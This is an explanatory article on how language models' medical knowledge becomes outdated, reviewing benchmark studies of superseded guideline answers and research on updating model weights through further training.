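# Keeping the Medical Knowledge of Language Models Up to Date

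## What does it mean for a model's medical knowledge to be static?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers train it on a very large collection of existing writing, and if that collection includes journal articles, drug labels and clinical guidelines, the model can answer medical questions. At some point the developers stop collecting text, but medicine keeps changing. Regulators approve old drugs for new groups of patients, and occasionally a large trial shows that a standard treatment does harm. The model's medical knowledge is static in the sense that it keeps giving the answers its training text supported until someone gives it newer information.

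### How facts get into the weights

Developers begin with pretraining. Software cuts the collected text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model one stretch after another. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, and the software compares this forecast with the token the author really wrote. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training tries to make the following sum, taken over all positions t, as small as possible:

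L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, and p_θ is the probability it gives to the true next token. A true token adds almost nothing to the sum if the model gave it a high probability, and a lot if the probability was low. After each batch of text, the software calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the sum, then moves it slightly that way. Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, has 70 billion weights, and Meta pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025).

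This procedure teaches a model facts only because they improve its predictions. Suppose the collection contains many sentences saying that pitolisant, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, treats daytime sleepiness in adult patients. Weights that make "adult" probable at that point in the sentence give a lower sum than weights that do not, so training moves the weights in that direction. When a user later asks who may take pitolisant, the same weights make "adults" the likely answer. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without consulting a document.

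Facts stored this way are hard to change. The weights contain no entry marked "pitolisant, minimum age" that an engineer could overwrite, and the weights that produce that answer also help produce many others. Pretraining also doesn't sort its material by date. An article from 2005 and one from 2022 arrive as the same kind of token sequence, and Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, warn that a model may therefore treat an outdated recommendation and its replacement as equally valid. As Vladika and colleagues point out, earlier research has linked how firmly a model memorizes a passage to how often it occurs in the training data, and websites and later papers have had more years to repeat an old finding.

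Much of the repetition happens outside the scientific literature. Dolma, the openly available text collection used to train the model OLMo 2, holds about 3 trillion tokens. About 70 billion of them, a little over 2%, come from academic papers in the index Semantic Scholar, and most of the rest come from web pages.

### The cutoff and the prompt

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as pairs of questions and good answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights through the same kind of small adjustments as pretraining. The developers then stop changing the weights and release the model. Every user gets the same weights, and conversations don't change them. If a doctor corrects an error, the model will repeat it in a new conversation unless the surrounding software has saved the correction and supplies it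 again.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a cutoff of October 2023 and came out seven months later, in May 2024. Llama 3.3 had a cutoff of December 2023 and came out almost twelve months later. Newer models have later cutoffs, but they too start to fall behind as soon as their developers stop gathering text. The cutoff is also less exact than a date suggests, because the training data cover the last months before it thinly. Many of the commentaries, textbooks and news stories that will repeat findings from those months have not been written when the data are gathered.

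Unlike the weights, the prompt changes from one question to the next. The prompt is all the text the model receives when it answers, including the user's question, usually some standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and any documents that a person or program has added. The model's answer depends on both the weights and the prompt. If a pharmacist pastes the current pitolisant label into the prompt and asks about a nine-year-old, the model can work from the label even though it learned an older answer in training. If the next user asks the same question without the label, the model is likely to give the older answer again. A prompt has a limited length and can't hold all of medicine, so a person or program has to select the relevant text.

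### From trial to guideline

New medical knowledge mostly starts with a clinical trial, in which researchers give a treatment to one group of patients and compare them with a group that gets something else. Single trials are often small, and their results disagree. Reviewers therefore write systematic reviews, for which they search for all the studies on a question, judge each one's quality by stated criteria, and combine the results, often by pooling the numbers in a meta-analysis. The best-known producer of these reviews is Cochrane, an international organization that also updates many of them as new evidence appears. Expert panels then use the reviews to write guidelines, which are recommendations for clinicians.

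In parallel, a drug company submits its trial results to a regulator, which approves the drug for a particular condition in particular patients. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The drug's label lists the approved use, doses and warnings, and the regulator can revise it later.

A clinical update is a dated change in what doctors accept as correct, and it can enter at any point along these routes. Trials are one cause, but the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the UK's health service, also reconsiders a recommendation when the law or national policy changes, when a drug leaves the market or receives a serious safety warning, or when the disease starts to behave differently.

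An ordinary example is the use of long-term antibiotics to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011, Cochrane reviewers concluded that large, properly randomized trials were still needed. By 2019, they thought the drugs might reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly and with an increase in resistant bacteria. A model that repeats the 2011 conclusion is wrong, and few users would notice.

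### How fast medical knowledge changes

Published figures for how often Cochrane reviews change their conclusions range from 4% to 33%. Vladika and colleagues cite two earlier papers for a range of 20 to 30%. In their own count, the verdict had changed at some point for 512 (33%) of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. Studies that followed a fixed group of reviews found much lower rates. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) took the reviews in Cochrane's database in 1998 and looked at them again in 2002. Of the 254 that had been updated, 23 (9%) had a changed conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) followed reviews from 2010 until June 2017 and found a changed conclusion in 8 of the 204 that were updated (4%).

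Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. French and colleagues included reviews for which a repeated search had found nothing new. All 23 changed conclusions were among the 137 reviews that had gained studies, or 17% of that group. Vladika and colleagues compared up to nine versions of a review from a 24-year period and reduced each conclusion to one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. A language model assigned the verdicts, and two annotators checked and corrected those for the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed. So 20 to 30% is a believable figure for conclusions that change at some point over many updates, but it is too high for a single update, for which 4 to 9% has better support.

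Counting changed conclusions also misses reviews that nobody has updated yet. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) looked instead for new evidence that ought to prompt an update, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that grew or shrank by at least half, or new information about harm. Across 100 reviews, such evidence appeared after a median of 5.5 years. It appeared within two years for 23 of them, and had already appeared by the day of publication for 7. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date fastest.

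Guidelines seem to last about as long. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that Shekelle and colleagues analyzed 17 guidelines from a US government agency and found that at most 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and about half were out of date after 5.8. An earlier study of NICE guidelines found a median life of five years. Guidelines can go longer than that before they are replaced. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between versions of nine NICE guidelines.

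Some recommendations are revised or withdrawn much sooner. During the COVID-19 pandemic, NICE continuously monitored 26 guidelines, searching for new evidence every week. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) measured how long each of the guidelines' 1,182 recommendations survived. The median was 739 days overall, 335 for recommendations about drugs and 775 for those about other kinds of treatment. A pandemic is a poor guide to the rest of medicine, and the events counted as ending a recommendation's life included withdrawals, small edits to the text, and evidence reviews that left the advice unchanged. Still, the gap between drugs and other treatments is wide, and a large share of people's questions are about drugs.

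At these rates, most of a model's medical knowledge stays correct for years. If a hospital is still using a model three and a half years after its cutoff, about one in ten of the guidelines that were valid at the cutoff will be out of date, at Shekelle's rate. But the model's answers will be as fluent and confident about those guidelines as about the rest.

### When medicine reverses itself

In the reviews that Vladika and colleagues collected, the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. A model that misses such a change will often just give advice that is too cautious. Missing a reversal is more dangerous. Intensive care units once used insulin to keep critically ill patients' blood sugar within a tight range, because earlier evidence suggested that this helped them. The NICE-SUGAR trial then found that tight control raised mortality compared with conventional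 control. Wu and colleagues use this case to argue that a model must stop recommending the old practice as well as learn the new evidence. The papers in favour of tight control are still in libraries and on the web, so the next round of pretraining will include them again.

Official advice does not always follow the newest trial, either. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials*, a systematic review of research on critically ill patients, identified seven treatments that guidelines first recommended or suggested because of a favourable trial at a single hospital. Current guidelines no longer support two of them but still suggest the other five, although larger trials across several hospitals found no clear effect on deaths. A model that matches current guidelines can therefore still give advice based on weak evidence.

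### The example of pitolisant

Pitolisant, sold as Wakix, makes a convenient test case because its official status has changed several times on known dates. Narcolepsy causes excessive daytime sleepiness and, in some patients, cataplexy, a sudden weakness of the muscles. The FDA has approved the drug in four steps, which the American Academy of Sleep Medicine lists in AASM's *FDA approves Wakix for cataplexy in pediatric narcolepsy* (2026):

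| Date | Patients | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Adults | Daytime sleepiness |
| October 2020 | Adults | Cataplexy |
| June 2024 | Children from six years | Daytime sleepiness |
| February 2026 | Children from six years | Cataplexy |

The original label, in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2019), restricted pitolisant to adults for lack of evidence that it was safe and effective in children. Measurements from 24 young patients after a single dose had suggested that children's exposure to the drug is two to three times that of adults. A later trial in patients aged 6 to 17 showed that pitolisant reduced both sleepiness and cataplexy. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with cutoffs in late 2023, can have learned only the adult version of the label. A model with a cutoff in 2025 could correctly answer whether an eight-year-old can take pitolisant for sleepiness but still be wrong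 about its use for cataplexy at that age.

The change also affects dosing. The FDA's current label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), sets the starting dose at 8.9 mg a day for adults and 4.45 mg for children, and limits children under 40 kg to 17.8 mg, half the adult maximum. A model that learned the new age limit but kept the old dosing would recommend starting a child on twice the right dose.

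*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a test of how well models absorb new facts, reduces the 2024 change to one question about the minimum age for pitolisant, where the old answer is 18 years and the new one is 6. Further training would adjust the model's weights using texts that state the new limit, until it answers 6 unaided. Knowledge editing would try to change only this fact, through a targeted change to the weights or a small added memory. Retrieval would leave the weights untouched, find the current label when someone asks about pitolisant, and place it in the prompt.

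## How out of date are the medical answers of language models?

Researchers test how out of date a model is by asking it questions whose correct answers have changed. They give it no documents and count how often it picks the new answer, the old one or something else. The most detailed test of this kind, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5 chose a superseded recommendation for about 15% of questions on revised guidelines. Vladika and colleagues report higher figures for Cochrane reviews, 32 to 41% across eight models, but guessing could account for much of that. Nearly all of these measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier.

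### Cochrane reviews with a changed verdict

The 512 changed verdicts that Vladika and colleagues counted come from MedRevQA, a larger set of 16,501 questions based on Cochrane reviews. The team collected the abstracts of all Cochrane reviews on PubMed, the main index of medical papers, from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of the three verdicts. Two annotators checked a random 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct. The 512 questions whose verdicts changed form a separate set, MedChangeQA, which includes both the latest verdict and the most recent earlier verdict that differed from it.

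Eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, answered using only what they had learned in training. They included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and two models with extra training on biomedical papers. On questions whose verdict had changed, the models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of their answers, with GPT-4o at 39.4%. The two biomedical models did no better than the rest, at about 37% each.

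A model that picked at random among the three verdicts would choose the outdated one a third of the time. OLMo 2 chose it no more often than that, and DeepSeek-V3 only seven percentage points more often. The models were also close to random guessing on another of the team's measures, macro recall, which is the share of questions a model gets right for each verdict, averaged over the three verdicts. Random guessing scores 33.3%, while the eight models scored between 30.8 and 39.3% against the latest verdicts and between 35.3 and 39.8% against the outdated ones. On the team's main score, which combines recall with precision, six of the eight agreed slightly better with the old verdicts than with the new, while Llama 3.3 agreed clearly better with the new ones.

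Of the 512 outdated verdicts, 237 were "not enough information", compared with 160 of the latest verdicts. A model that tends to answer cautiously will therefore look out of date regardless of what it has learned.

The models' written explanations provide better evidence. Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a wrong verdict because it misread the question or made a reasoning error. But when they read a large number of answers, they found that outdated references were the most common explanation for a wrong verdict. The models often cited reviews and meta-analyses that were many years old.

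On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before. The models' training cutoffs fell in 2023, which could explain poor results on reviews from 2023 and 2024, but not on those from 2017 to 2022.

The team looked for a possible cause in Dolma, the training data of OLMo 2, which is the only one of the eight models whose training data is fully open. They searched for the title of every review with Infini-gram, a tool that counts exact phrases in very large text collections. The typical number of hits fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the most recent. The name of Cochrane's journal alone appeared 144,493 times, often on ordinary websites. Since training favours whatever the text repeats most, this pattern fits the weaker scores on recent reviews. It doesn't prove the cause, however, because a title count doesn't show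 whether the surrounding passage gives the old conclusion or the new one.

### Successive versions of the same guideline

A Cochrane verdict summarizes the state of the evidence, and experts can disagree about whether "not enough information" is the right label. Models are easier to test on guidelines because guidelines tell doctors what to do. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on guideline changes they had simulated, and Guan and colleagues used real changes in their test, TempoMed-Bench.

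They began with 23,195 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles, that had the word "guideline" in the title or article-type label. A language model discarded papers that were not guidelines from a professional society, then looked for earlier guidelines by the same organization on the same topic as each remaining paper. The team filled gaps using PubMed's lists of similar articles and ended up with 3,411 chains of successive versions of a guideline.

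Where the full texts were available, a language model compared the newest version with each earlier one and extracted recommendations that had changed. A second model checked that both versions addressed the same disease, patients and decision, and that the newer one did more than add detail. This left 721 pairs. One pair, from Spanish cancer societies, concerns patients whose rectal tumour seems to have disappeared after treatment before surgery. In 2021, the societies reserved a "watch and wait" approach for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In 2025, they told doctors to present it as an option because its outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

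Each pair became a multiple-choice question in the style of a medical licensing exam. The question describes a patient, names the organization and the year of its guideline, and asks what that guideline recommends. One option matches the new version and one the old version, two are plausible but match neither, and the fifth is "I don't know". To keep the position of an option from influencing the result, the team asked every question in several arrangements. These are the results for seven of the 14 models, in percent of all answers:

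| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither | Don't know or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 8 | 2 | 46 |
| MedGemma 27B | 54 | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| MedGemma 4B | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 27 | 16 | 4 |

The two options that match neither version provide a baseline for guessing, which the Cochrane test lacks. If GPT-5 had guessed whenever it didn't know the new recommendation, it would have picked these two options about twice as often as the outdated one. Instead, it picked the outdated option five times as often as both of them together, so most of its substantive errors were former recommendations. This may be partly because the old recommendation often resembles the new one more closely than the invented options do.

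GPT-4o has the lowest share of outdated answers in the table only because it so often declined to answer. When it chose one of the two real versions, it chose the old one 14% of the time, not far below GPT-5's 18%.

The share of current answers may overstate how up to date the models' knowledge is. Language models wrote the questions, and some of the correct options could be easy to spot. In a published example about safety checklists in radiotherapy, the current option is the longest and most detailed of the four recommendations, so a model could pick it without having seen the guideline.

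Guan and colleagues then grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the model's cutoff. Like Vladika and colleagues, they suspect that older advice appears more often in the training text.

### What earlier guidelines recommended

A doctor reading a patient's record from 2022, or a researcher interpreting an old trial, needs to know what guidelines recommended at the time. To test whether models can recall earlier recommendations, Guan and colleagues changed only the year in their questions, so that the former recommendation became the correct answer.

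One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. She is not obese under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, which set the threshold at a BMI of 25. Under the 2024 version, doctors should also confirm excess fat by another measure, such as waist circumference, and then look for resulting damage to health, whatever the BMI, so she would be diagnosed with clinical obesity.

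The models' accuracy on the older versions was only 25 to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may have caused the models to lose earlier recommendations. Another possibility is that the models retain both versions but give too little weight to the year in the question.

A further experiment tested whether models could tell when a recommendation changed. For guidelines with exactly two versions, the team turned the old and new recommendations into a pair of statements. They then asked whether the model agreed with each statement according to the latest guideline as of a given year, for years from 2000 to 2026. A model that dates the change correctly should accept the old statement until the update and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this for about 4% of the pairs and GPT-4.1 for 2%. GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern from year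 to year in 78% of the pairs. In another 13%, it accepted the new recommendation and rejected the old one for every year, including years before the new one existed. MedGemma 4B gave erratic answers for only 35% of the pairs, but mostly because it agreed with both statements in every year for 53% of them.

The 78% probably overstates the problem. One stray answer among more than 50 can spoil a pattern. A model also loses credit for correctly rejecting a recommendation in years before anyone had issued it, because it must accept the old statement for every year before the update. The earliest guideline in the set dates from 2001. The sample also seems to have been small, since the published percentages fit a set of 55 pairs. Still, GPT-5 found the right year for only about two of those pairs, and fewer than one in ten of its patterns switched cleanly from the old statement to the new one at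 any year.

### The effect of two search tools

Guan and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search for the answer. They tried two systems for agentic retrieval, in which the model decides for itself what to look up. ToolUniverse gives a model access to a large set of biomedical tools, including searches of PubMed and of FDA data. Biomni is a general-purpose biomedical agent that carries out research tasks on its own. The table shows accuracy in percent:

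| Model | Guideline version in question | No tools | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Current | 78.1 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Earlier | 27.4 | 30.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | Current | 79.7 | 85.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | Earlier | 37.7 | 51.9 | 43.6 |

These figures use a different base from GPT-5's 71%, which counted all answers. They appear to leave out invalid answers and "I don't know", because removing those from the main results raises GPT-5's score to almost exactly 80%. The columns in this table can be compared only with one another.

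On current guidelines, the tools changed GPT-4.1's score by about one point. GPT-5's score rose almost six points with ToolUniverse and fell three with Biomni. The largest gain was 14 points, for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on earlier guidelines, but the model was still wrong almost half the time.

Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a model wrongly answered a question about follow-up after drug treatment for a gastrointestinal stromal tumour, a rare cancer of the digestive tract, according to a 2022 Spanish guideline. The model's first search of PubMed returned nothing. A web search then listed the guideline among nine results, and the model fetched its PubMed record but still chose the wrong answer. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicting information in the other documents. The lack of a follow-up schedule in the PubMed record's abstract may also have contributed.

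### A jump at the cutoff

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* concludes, by contrast, that the age of the training data matters more than the size of the model. The researchers compared the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. They generated 363 multiple-choice questions from the recommendations that had changed and put them to five models from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama families. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, with cutoffs before June 2023, did much worse than the three models with later cutoffs. Those three, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all scored above 90%.

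The comparison can't fully support that conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B are older and generally weaker models, and would probably do worse on a hard medical exam even if none of the answers had changed. The cutoffs are also partly guesswork, as a June 2026 record of the same study, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), calls them "assumed". A better test would compare models of similar ability with different cutoffs.

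Even so, a jump in the COVID-19 study is compatible with the slope in TempoMed-Bench, because the two studies vary different things. The COVID-19 study compares models from before and after a single update, so any effect of the cutoff appears as a jump. TempoMed-Bench holds the model fixed and averages over hundreds of updates from 2008 to 2026, on topics that attract very different amounts of attention.

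How quickly other writers repeat an update probably matters too. Suppose an ordinary guideline is mentioned equally often every year. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 will have been trained on about eight years of mentions for a guideline from the end of 2016, but only one year for a guideline from the end of 2023. If more mentions make correct recall more likely, accuracy will gradually decline for newer guidelines, even those published long before the cutoff. But newspapers, hospitals and health agencies repeated COVID-19 advice within days, so a model whose training data reached past an update would have been trained on many mentions of it. GPT-4o's results fit this account. It scored over 90% on the COVID-19 questions but gave the current answer to only 45% of the questions in TempoMed-Bench, although its refusals explain part of the gap.

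Accuracy in TempoMed-Bench doesn't collapse after a model's cutoff, even though the model can't have read guidelines published after that date. New recommendations often follow earlier trials, which the model may have learned about. It may also work out the answer from the way the options are written. A moderate drop at the cutoff could also easily go unnoticed, because the benchmark's 721 questions cover 19 years, an average of 38 a year. With 38 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction.

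In tests built from patient cases, models generally score somewhat lower on cases published after their training cutoff. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns published case reports into exam questions that follow a patient from first visit to long-term care. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from the period its training data covered and almost ten points less on cases published after its cutoff. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases from after their cutoff than on the full collection. The largest drop was about four points, for Kimi K2. Because the full collection includes the later cases, this comparison understates the difference.

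Neither result measures outdated knowledge alone. A model may have seen the older cases and their diagnoses during training, which would raise its scores on them even if medical knowledge hadn't changed. Both teams cite this leakage and outdated knowledge as causes, but their figures don't separate the two.

### Results for models from 2026

The newest large model tested in TempoMed-Bench and in the COVID-19 study was GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. There is less evidence on later models, and it is less direct.

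*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models from early 2026 could assign a cancer's stage, which describes how far it has spread and helps to decide the treatment. The test used 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, and expert reviewers had checked the answers against the current guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. Without any updating, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, got 57.6%. Staging is difficult even for a model that knows the current rules, so the three larger models' error rate of about one in three is an upper limit on the effect of outdated knowledge in this test.

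The same team also used an older test, MedGUIDE, whose answers on non-small-cell lung cancer they consider largely outdated because NCCN has since changed its advice. A high score is therefore a bad sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the old answers in 85% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 51%. Some of those answers may still be valid, and the questions may steer a model towards the answer they were written for. But the result suggests that two of the leading models of early 2026 could still easily be led to give superseded cancer advice. A low score doesn't show that a model is current, though. Qwen3-4B matched only 33% of the old answers, and it was the weakest of the four on current staging.

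*Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a smaller study, compares answers from ChatGPT and Gemini with a 2025 guideline on how long patients should stop taking blood thinners before regional anesthesia, such as an injection near the spine. ChatGPT agreed with the guideline in 64% of evaluations and Gemini in 62%. ChatGPT recommended too short a wait in 20%, an error that can lead to severe complications, and gave no specific time in 16%. Gemini made dangerous errors in 12% and was overcautious in 22%. These error rates include every kind of mistake, and an outdated waiting time is only one possible cause.

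For models from the second half of 2026, the best available result measures how well they use new text in their prompts. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used the guideline chains from TempoMed-Bench to assemble 1,709 changed recommendations. They gave each model the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and asked it to write the updated recommendation. The test therefore does not estimate how much the GPT-5.6 models know unaided.

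GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 14 models. According to the LLM judge, another language model that graded the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the direction of the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, and included every important part of the change in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, the three figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%. An incomplete answer might leave out which patients the new advice applies to, or keep an old dose.

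Two physicians assessed 300 answers independently of the LLM judge and were somewhat stricter than it was. They found that 144 answers left out some or all of the guideline change, and that 61 of these were clinically incorrect. The sample oversampled difficult kinds of change, so the proportions don't apply to guideline updates in general.

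## How far can further training bring a model up to date?

Further training can add new medical facts to a model, but the model usually loses some old ones, and the outcome depends heavily on how the training texts present each fact. The best medical result comes from Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*. They trained a mid-sized model on many rewordings of Brazil's official guidelines, which raised its score on open questions about the guidelines from 28% to 86%. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had less success training commercial models on one question and answer for each guideline change. The best of those models applied 54% of the changes correctly to patient cases.

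### Old statements outnumber new ones

Suppose a pretraining collection contains 1,000 texts that give the minimum age for treating daytime sleepiness with pitolisant. The 900 older texts say "18 years" and the 100 newer ones say "6 years". Suppose also that nothing else in the texts helps the model to tell the two groups apart. If the model gives "18 years" the probability p and "6 years" the remaining 1 − p, these texts add the following amount to the sum that training tries to minimize:

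L(p) = −900 log p − 100 log(1 − p)

The sum is smallest where 900/p equals 100/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9, so the best-fitting model gives the old answer a probability of 90%. Its average loss is about 0.33 per text, using natural logarithms. A model that gave 90% to the current answer would have an average loss of 2.08, and training would push it back towards "18 years". If the software always picks the most probable answer, every user will get the old age limit until the new texts outnumber the 900 old ones.

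Real texts contain clues, such as dates. A model can lower its loss by predicting "18 years" in an article from 2019 and "6 years" in one from 2025, so pretraining can in principle teach it both rules. But users rarely mention a date when they ask about a drug, and the models that Guan and colleagues tested used the year poorly even when the question included it.

Developers can also continue pretraining on new texts alone. The loss is then summed over only those texts, and if they all say "6 years", it is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. Enough further training will therefore outweigh the 900 old texts, at least in sentences that resemble the new ones. It is less certain that the model will apply the new limit to questions that look different, or that it will keep its other knowledge.

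### Reciting a fact and using it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can recite a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer most questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of them, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model that had seen each biography more than a thousand times still failed on the questions.

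Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. It was 41% when the biographies were reworded but not shuffled, and 70% when the same six sentences were shuffled five times.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the details from the model's internal activity at different points in the text. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, the classifier could almost never identify the employer from the person's name, and succeeded only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned something like "a person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta", which is useless when a question contains only the name. When the model had been trained on five varied versions of each biography, the classifier could read nearly every detail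 as soon as the name appeared.

A new drug approval may at first appear mainly in the label and a few announcements that copy its wording. A model trained on those could complete the label's sentence correctly and still give the previous age limit when a parent asks. But developers may not need to reword every document. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the model also correctly answered more questions about people whose biographies they had not varied.

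More recent experiments use many more versions. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used a language model to write 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, in styles ranging from news items to forum replies. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 24 varied examples per fact with training on a single repeated statement. One invented fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and one question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained on the repeated statement often mentioned the right fact without drawing the right conclusion. The share of answers that at least contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question correctly.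 Varied examples reduced this gap to three or four points.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also learn a fact in only one direction, which researchers call the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A model trained to name his mother often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and larger models have the same problem.

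Next-token prediction is a likely cause. When a model learns to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", training strengthens the link from his name to hers but gives the model no practice in predicting his name from hers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model trained only on the forward relation, the weights that would hold the reverse relation are zero after training, so the correct answer has no advantage over the wrong ones.

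Labels and approval notices usually start with the drug, while doctors start with the patient. A model trained on a sentence saying that the FDA has approved pitolisant for children with narcolepsy may not mention pitolisant when a doctor asks which drugs an eight-year-old with narcolepsy can take. Training texts should therefore state each update both ways, from drug to patient and from patient to drug.

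However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a reversed statement has to follow from the original, so swapping the two halves of a sentence is not enough. The approval implies that pitolisant is one of the options for the eight-year-old, but not that it is the best one.

### How new facts damage old ones

The sum that training lowers covers only the texts in the current round. This is why further training succeeds on new texts, and also why it can cause catastrophic forgetting. Each weight helps to produce many answers, so a change that makes "6 years" more likely for pitolisant may also alter the model's answer about another drug. The change still lowers the sum, because none of the new texts mentions that other drug. These side effects can add up over thousands of small adjustments.

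Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued the pretraining of six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after each model's cutoff, and asked the models about news from before and after that date. Five of the six improved on the later news. But across 191 comparisons, covering different models and training settings, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. On true/false questions about later news, the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 went from wrong to right on 25% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13%.

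Some of that gain probably didn't come from new knowledge. The same model improved by 12 percentage points on true/false questions about later news but by 17 points on those about earlier news, so the extra training seems to have made it better at true/false questions in general. Its multiple-choice results look more like real updating, because it gained 6 points on later news and only 2 on earlier news.

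Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model invent answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced this 2024 finding in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They tested a small Qwen model on questions from Wikipedia to find out which facts it knew, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts held out for testing reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop.

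Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the forgetting was caused by the number of new facts or by their similarity to old ones. They taught the model facts about invented places, some with names that resembled real ones and others with random codes for names. After learning that a place called Bergadena was in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. If this also holds in medicine, teaching a model a new dose for one drug is most likely to disturb what it has learned about similar drugs, and a test of unrelated knowledge would not detect the damage.

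Repeated updates make the problem worse. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) found that models forgot earlier tasks when researchers fine-tuned them on one biomedical task after another. O'Neill and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one at a time, then asked it about the first nineteen. It answered 1% correctly when each round of training had repeated a single statement, and 46% when each round had used varied examples.

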